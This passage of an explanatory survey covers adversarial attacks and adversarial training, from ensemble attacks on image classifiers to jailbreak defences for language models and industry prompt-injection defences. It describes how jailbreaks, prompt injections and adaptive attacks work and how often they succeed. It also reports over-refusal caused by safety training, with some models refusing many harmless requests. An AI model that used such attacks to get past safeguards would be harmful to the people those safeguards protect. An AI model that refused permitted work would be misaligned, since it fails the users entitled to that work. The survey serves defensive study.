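Suppose there are two inputs and the true gradient is (3, 4). Moving along (1, 0) raises the loss by 3 per unit of distance, and multiplying the direction by 3 and by d = 2 gives the estimate (6, 0). The same calculation along (0, 1) gives the estimate (0, 8). The two estimates average to (3, 4), the true gradient. Estimates from random directions match it only on average, and each one can be far off.

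The gradient with respect to a model's weight doesn't need to be estimated, because it is that model's loss plus the known effect of the regulariser, so only the perturbation step becomes less accurate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the procedure converges with an error of order 1/T + 1/b + d/q, where T is the number of iterations, b is the number of random samples used to estimate the loss, d is the dimension of the input, and q is the number of directions tried per iteration. The last term grows with the input's dimension, and for a CIFAR-10 picture it falls to 1 only when the attacker tries about 3,072 directions per iteration. This is a worst-case bound, so practical attacks may need far fewer. But even with ten directions, four models and 100 iterations, the attacker needs 4 × 11 × 100 = 4,400 queries for one picture.

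The proof requires the objective to be strongly concave in the weights, meaning that it curves downwards at no less than some fixed rate. The regulariser provides this, so it is necessary for the theory as well as useful for stability.

### Later ensemble attacks

Most later work combines several surrogate models to fool a target outside the set, so researchers measure success on that unseen target. But the models still conflict. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* that earlier methods transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers because their gradients are very different.

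The table gives their average success rates on nine undefended transformers and eight undefended convolutional networks, all for ImageNet. Every attack uses the same basic iterative method without momentum.

| Attack | How it combines the surrogates | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Averages their predictions | 20.3% | 27.6% |
| SVRE | Reduces the variance of the gradients | 18.9% | 32.4% |
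| AdaEA | Adjusts each model's contribution and filters out conflicting gradients | 30.8% | 41.6% |
| CWA | Looks for flat regions of the loss | 30.5% | 21.3% |
| SMER | Attacks the models one at a time and learns weights for them | 32.6% | 38.7% |
| CSA | Uses several saved copies from one model's training | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| NAMEA | Also attacks areas that each model tends to ignore | 46.7% | 51.0% |

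Zou and colleagues developed their own method, NAMEA. When they covered the areas of a picture that mattered most to ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of transformers fell by no more than 10%. Areas that one type of network ignores may therefore matter to the other.

In each iteration, NAMEA runs a series of steps on randomly chosen surrogates and keeps the final gradient. It then repeats the steps with the image areas most important to each surrogate replaced by random noise, which forces the surrogate to rely on the rest of the image. Finally, it adds the second gradient to the first only outside the important areas, so that the two don't interfere inside them.

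NAMEA leads by a large margin, but the basic method also matters. Adding momentum to the plain ensemble raised its success rate from 20.3% to 39.3% on transformers and from 27.6% to 46.3% on convolutional networks, a bigger gain than any earlier ensemble method achieved without momentum.

These results may not hold for adversarially trained targets, which resist most perturbations made on standard surrogates. An attacker could add a robust surrogate to the set, since such surrogates work better against robust targets. But the robust model's small gradients would have little influence on a plain average of the losses, so the attacker would probably need adaptive weights or capped losses to benefit from it.

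### The same weights in training

A defender can use learned weights to train one model against several kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues give each type of perturbation its own δᵢ and its own weight:

min over θ of E [ max over w and δ₁, …, δ_K of Σ wᵢ L(θ, x + δᵢ, y) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖² ].

Training alternates between one update of the model's parameters and several PGD steps on the perturbations and the attacks' weights. The most damaging attack gets the largest weight, so the model trains hardest against it. At γ = 0 the objective matches that of Tramèr and Boneh's training on the most harmful perturbation type, and as γ grows it approaches that of their training on all types together. Unlike the min-max attack, this procedure has no general guarantee of convergence, because the loss isn't concave in the perturbations.

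Accuracy under all the attacks together can't exceed accuracy under the most damaging one, which parallels the bound on joint success. The table shows results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbation limits of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1). MSD is the earlier method that takes whichever norm's step raises the loss most.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
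|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 47.8% | 57.5% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| Most harmful type | 81.0% | 39.2% | 62.0% | 36.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all types | 84.6% | 40.7% | 65.5% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.4% | 64.9% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| Learned weights | 81.5% | 46.9% | 64.4% | 52.3% | 46.2% |

In the last three rows, accuracy under all the attacks is less than one point below accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack alone. Learned weights raised accuracy under all the attacks mainly by improving ℓ∞ robustness. Compared with averaging, they lowered ℓ1 robustness by 6.5 points and clean accuracy by 3.1 points. Training on the most harmful type did much worse than averaging, which fits the concern that putting all the weight on one attack makes training unstable.

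On MNIST, learned weights gave 59.3% accuracy under all three attacks, compared with 55.9% for MSD. ℓ∞ robustness was almost 18 points higher, but ℓ1 robustness was nearly 10 points lower, so someone who expects mainly ℓ1 attacks would be better off with MSD.

The benefit was much smaller in Wang and colleagues' earlier experiments, which combined only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on MNIST. Compared with averaging, learned weights raised an MLP's accuracy under the stronger of the two attacks from 72.2% to 73.4%, and LeNet's from 84.3% to 84.8%. The weight of the ℓ2 attack did increase, as intended, when the researchers raised the ℓ2 limit and kept the ℓ∞ limit fixed. But ℓ∞ and ℓ2 regions can overlap heavily, and when they do, a model that resists one attack already resists much of the other, so adjusting the weights helps less.

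## Adversarial training of language and vision-language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its reply one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training can make jailbreaks succeed less often, but the method used for images has to change, because a token can't be altered slightly the way a pixel's colour value can.

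### What changes with text

PGD needs small steps, but an attacker who changes text can only replace one token with another. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement would help, so the attack has to try many candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, so repeating the search for every training prompt is slow.

A small perturbation limit also doesn't capture which prompts are dangerous. For images, the limit is meant to ensure that a frog still looks like a frog. But two prompts can ask for the same harmful thing with almost no words in common, and changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the goals differ too. A classifier should keep its label when a picture changes slightly, while a language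 model should avoid harmful output whatever prompt it receives.

For language models, the attack success rate usually means the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer, as judged by another model. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

### Training on prompts found by search

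The most direct approach is to search for jailbreaks during training and teach the model to refuse them. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2024 with R2D2, a method they published alongside HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Let x be a harmful request, h a harmful reply to it and s a safe reply, and let q be an ordinary question with answer a. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective as

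min over θ of −E[log p(s | x\*) + log(1 − p(h | x\*))] − E[log p(a | q)].

The inner step searches for x\*, the prompt that makes the harmful reply most likely. The outer step makes the safe reply to x\* more likely and the harmful one less likely. The last term preserves the model's answers to ordinary questions. Unlike adversarial training on images, which discards its perturbations after each update, R2D2 keeps a pool of prompts and improves some of them at each iteration, which avoids repeating part of the search.

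### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, perturbs the embeddings instead of the tokens, so PGD works as it does on images.

Let e(x) be the embeddings of the request. The inner step looks for the perturbation δ\* that makes the harmful reply most likely, with an ℓ2 limit of ε on the change to each token's embedding. The outer step minimises

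α · E[log p(h | e(x) + δ\*) − log p(s | e(x) + δ\*)] − E[log p(a | q)],

where α sets the weight of the adversarial part.

The CAT loss has no lower bound. If training reduces the probability of a harmful reply from 10% to 1%, the loss falls by 2.3α, and reducing it to 0.1% lowers the loss by another 2.3α. Under R2D2's objective, the first reduction lowers the loss by only about 0.1 and the second by about 0.01. CAT therefore keeps rewarding changes that no longer matter in practice, possibly at the expense of ordinary answers. Fu and Wang ignore the adversarial loss once it passes a threshold, but Hu and colleagues found that removing such thresholds improved robustness.

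A variant called CAPO trains the model to prefer the safe reply more strongly than its original version did, by a fixed margin. Training therefore has a target to stop at and doesn't need a set of ordinary questions.

Both methods are fast. In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT took 13 to 17 minutes for each model of about seven or eight billion parameters.

### Why perturbed embeddings help against real prompts

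A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so CAT trains the model on inputs that nobody could type. Fu and Wang offer a theory of why this still helps against real prompts. They study a simplified transformer that receives N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ. The model's expected error under attack is then at most a constant plus a multiple of

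(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Training with a larger ε lowers the bound, even though the attacker perturbs the inputs and not the embeddings.

Uneven stretching raises the bound. With ε = 1, singular values of 3 and 1 make the fraction (81 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 41, while two singular values of 2, which have the same average, make it (16 + 16)/(16 + 1), or about 1.9. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of the singular values to the CAT loss.

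The theory does not account for the accuracy a model loses by becoming robust. If the embedding matrix stays fixed and ε grows, the model's predictions shrink towards zero. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly stable but useless, and the constant in the bound is large enough to allow an error of that size. The proof also concerns linear regression with a simplified loss, so it makes the transfer from embeddings to prompts plausible but gives little indication of how much to expect in a chat model.

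Fu and Wang tested both methods on 100 harmful requests with six attacks, at ε = 0.05. The success rates below are averages calculated from their results for each attack. The win rate is how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to those of an older model, after correcting for length.

| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
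| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT made attacks succeed much less often on most of the models, but it also lowered their win rates by 14 to 75 percentage points. After CAT, Mistral-7B's answers were usually worse than the older model's, although they had usually been better before.

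Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT improves the trade-off, and it does seem better on Vicuna and Llama-2. On Vicuna, its win rate is 28 points higher than CAT's, while attacks succeed about three points more often. But on Llama-3.1 it loses 16 more points of win rate than CAT does and is slightly less robust on average. The experiment is also weak evidence that the penalty itself helps. ER-CAT put less weight on the adversarial loss (α = 0.1, against 0.5 for CAT), which could explain some of the higher win rates. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty fivefold on two models, neither robustness nor win rate showed a clear trend.

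### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the adversarial loss over the training examples, so a few requests on which the model is still very vulnerable can have little influence. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives these requests more weight. WARDEN uses the same worst-case weighting as the min-max attack on several models, but it weights examples instead of models and limits how far the weights can move from equal.

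Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from equal weights by KL divergence, which makes the best weights easy to calculate. An example with loss L gets a weight proportional to exp(L/τ), so a larger τ makes the weights more even. For three examples with losses of 0, 1 and 3, the weights are 29%, 32% and 39% when τ = 10, and 4%, 11% and 84% when τ = 1. One version of WARDEN learns τ along with the model's parameters, and another recalculates it at every iteration.

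The method changes only how training combines the losses, so it can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT (which combines perturbed embeddings with searched prompts). The table gives some of the results, averaged over four types of attack. The harmless-query columns show performance on 40 simple, harmless questions.

| Model, base method and version | Attack success without WARDEN | With WARDEN | Harmless queries without WARDEN | With WARDEN |
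|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO, recalculated | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO, recalculated | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT, learned | 10.0% | 5.6% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT, recalculated | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, learned | 6.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, recalculated | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

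CAPO makes Mistral-7B much more robust with little downside. With CAPO, however, Zephyr-7B failed on more than half of the harmless questions, so much of its apparent robustness may come from refusing too often. Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal on Llama-3-8B, but not this larger drop. The drop was hardly visible in standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, since Zephyr-7B's scores on three of them fell by less than three points.

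The smaller gains are uncertain. The researchers used only 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes the result for most attacks by 2.5 points. Retraining CAT on Llama-3-8B gave 6.3% attack success and 100% on harmless queries, while the released CAT version of the same model had 1.3% and 85%. That difference is as large as many of the improvements credited to WARDEN.

The averages also hide a persistent weakness to GCG, an attack that optimises a prompt for the particular model. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests against both the original Llama-2-7B and the retrained CAT version. On Llama-3-8B, its success rate rose from 10% before CAT training to 22.5% after. That is a difference of only five of the 40 requests, but it gives no sign that CAT helped.

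### Perturbing the inner activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the perturbation further inside the network, to the activations between layers. Very different jailbreaks may change these activations in similar ways, so this training could teach a model to resist jailbreaks whose prompts it never saw in training.

Call the part of the model before the perturbation f and the part after it g, and let ℓ be the loss on a given reply. The targeted version of LAT solves

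min over θ of max over δ of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), s) − ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), h).

The inner step finds a perturbation that makes the safe reply less likely and the harmful one more likely. The outer step trains the model to do the reverse while the perturbation is present.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared their own defence with LAT. For LAT, they perturbed the embeddings and three deeper layers, with an ℓ2 limit of 6 and 16 steps of PGD. They tested the models on 12 kinds of jailbreak. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers.

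| Model | Safety: original | With LAT | Instruction following: original | With LAT | Knowledge: original | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 65.7 | 44.6 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 25.7 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 17.4 | 68.2 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 72.7 |

The two safest models lost most of their ability to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's fluency score also fell from almost 100 to 32 out of 100, so some of its "safe" answers were probably just badly written. These losses may not be typical of LAT. Assogba and colleagues had no reason to tune a rival method carefully, and they used the same perturbation limit for every model, even though activations can differ greatly in size between models.

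### Training without a fixed harmful reply

Targeted LAT always pushes the model towards a harmful reply chosen in advance. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this exposes the model to too few kinds of failure, since jailbroken models may answer directly, play a role or write code.

Their inner step learns many directions, v₁ to v_K, at once. It adds each direction v_k to the activations in an early layer and measures the average change c_k in a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then makes these changes the columns of a matrix C and maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values. This favours directions whose effects are large, consistent across requests and different from those of the other directions. For example, two changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are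 at right angles.

The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under each of these directions. It also keeps the model's probabilities on harmless requests close to those of the original model.

The table shows the average StrongREJECT score over seven attacks, calculated from the published results. The score is a grade from 0 to 100 for how harmful and useful the answers are, so it isn't an attack success rate. The last three columns show over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

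| Model | Harmfulness: original | Targeted LAT | Target-free | Over-refusal: original | Targeted LAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Target-free training made all three models safer than targeted LAT did. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, though still two to three times as many as the original models. Average accuracy on general tests fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The over-refusal figures may be too favourable, because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench. A model trained on such prompts may do worse on borderline requests written in a different style.

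Most of the advantage on Llama-3-8B came from one code-based attack, where the score fell to 8.3, compared with 19.2 for targeted LAT. Without that attack, the two averages would be 3.5 and 4.5. This fits the claim that training on more varied failures helps against unusual attacks. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B also supports the claim, because training with the 64 most different directions worked as well as training with all 512.

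In this study, targeted LAT lowered the models' scores on general tests by 1.3 to 4.3 points, far less than the losses in instruction following that Assogba and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, tests and settings, so neither shows how much LAT lowers performance in general.

In related work, *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains a small separate network to push jailbroken activations back towards refusal. During training, an inner step searches for activations the network can't yet correct, and the network is trained to correct them. The reported attack success rates are mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak.

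### Requests missing from the training data

A model can resist an optimised attack and still answer a harmful request that someone has reworded or translated. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which contains only a few hundred or thousand requests. Perturbing the embeddings covers inputs close to each of those requests but leaves most of the language uncovered. They cite Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

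Their method, DAT, resembles training image models on generated pictures. A diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, generates varied requests that fit a given harmful reply. Filtering leaves 1,600 training requests, and CAT then perturbs their embeddings. Hu and colleagues limit only the number of attack steps, not the size of the perturbation.

They prove that the robust loss on generated requests differs from the loss on real ones by at most 2Mκ, where M is the largest possible loss and κ measures how far the generator's distribution is from the real one. If M is 10 and κ is 0.05, the gap is at most 1. The result is hard to use because nobody knows κ for real harmful requests and a loss based on log probabilities has no upper limit.

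Hu and colleagues report that DAT makes models considerably more robust than earlier methods do. Chen and colleagues, who were promoting target-free training, found a smaller gain over targeted LAT in their tests. The average harmfulness score with DAT was 8.7 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 10.2 with targeted LAT, and 6.3 against 6.6 on Llama-3-8B. All three models also refused fewer harmless requests when trained with DAT than with targeted LAT.

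### Robust image encoders

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, which the language model processes along with the embeddings of the text. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can run PGD on the picture through the whole model to change the model's description of it, or to get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

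Many open vision-language models, including LLaVA, use the image encoder from CLIP. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made this encoder robust without labels or text. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, their objective is

min over φ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ].

The inner step perturbs the image to move the new encoder's output as far as possible from the original encoder's output for the unaltered image. The outer step trains the new encoder to reduce this distance. Because its outputs stay close to those the language model was trained on, the new encoder can replace the original without retraining the rest of the model. This made LLaVA much more robust to small image perturbations, with some loss of quality on unaltered images, as in image classifiers.

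*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) argues that brief fine-tuning limits how robust the encoder can become. It uses encoders adversarially trained on much larger datasets and trains the vision-language model to work with them. The paper reports that this makes the model more robust when describing pictures and answering questions about them than replacing the encoder alone does. The approach takes more training because the language model has to learn to use a new encoder's output.

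A robust image encoder defends only against small changes to pixels. It should still correctly encode the text on a sign in a photograph, and that text may be a harmful instruction. Text prompts don't pass through the image encoder. The language model in a multimodal system therefore needs to be robust too.

### What developers report

Companies have mainly described adversarial training as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent will read. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 on automatically generated attacks. According to the company, this made the model more resistant without significantly reducing its general ability, but some adaptive attacks still worked.

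Anthropic wrote in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) that it exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards it for not following them. In the company's own test, an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser. The test included other safeguards, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of training alone. In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar approach for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, in which an automated attacker repeatedly finds new injections and the company trains the agent against them. OpenAI also said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be completely solved.

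These are the companies' own results, and outsiders can't repeat the training or check what it contributed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some that rely on training, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem with image classifiers in 2018. The 2025 study didn't test the companies' own adversarial training, but its results are a reason to be cautious about the companies' claims.
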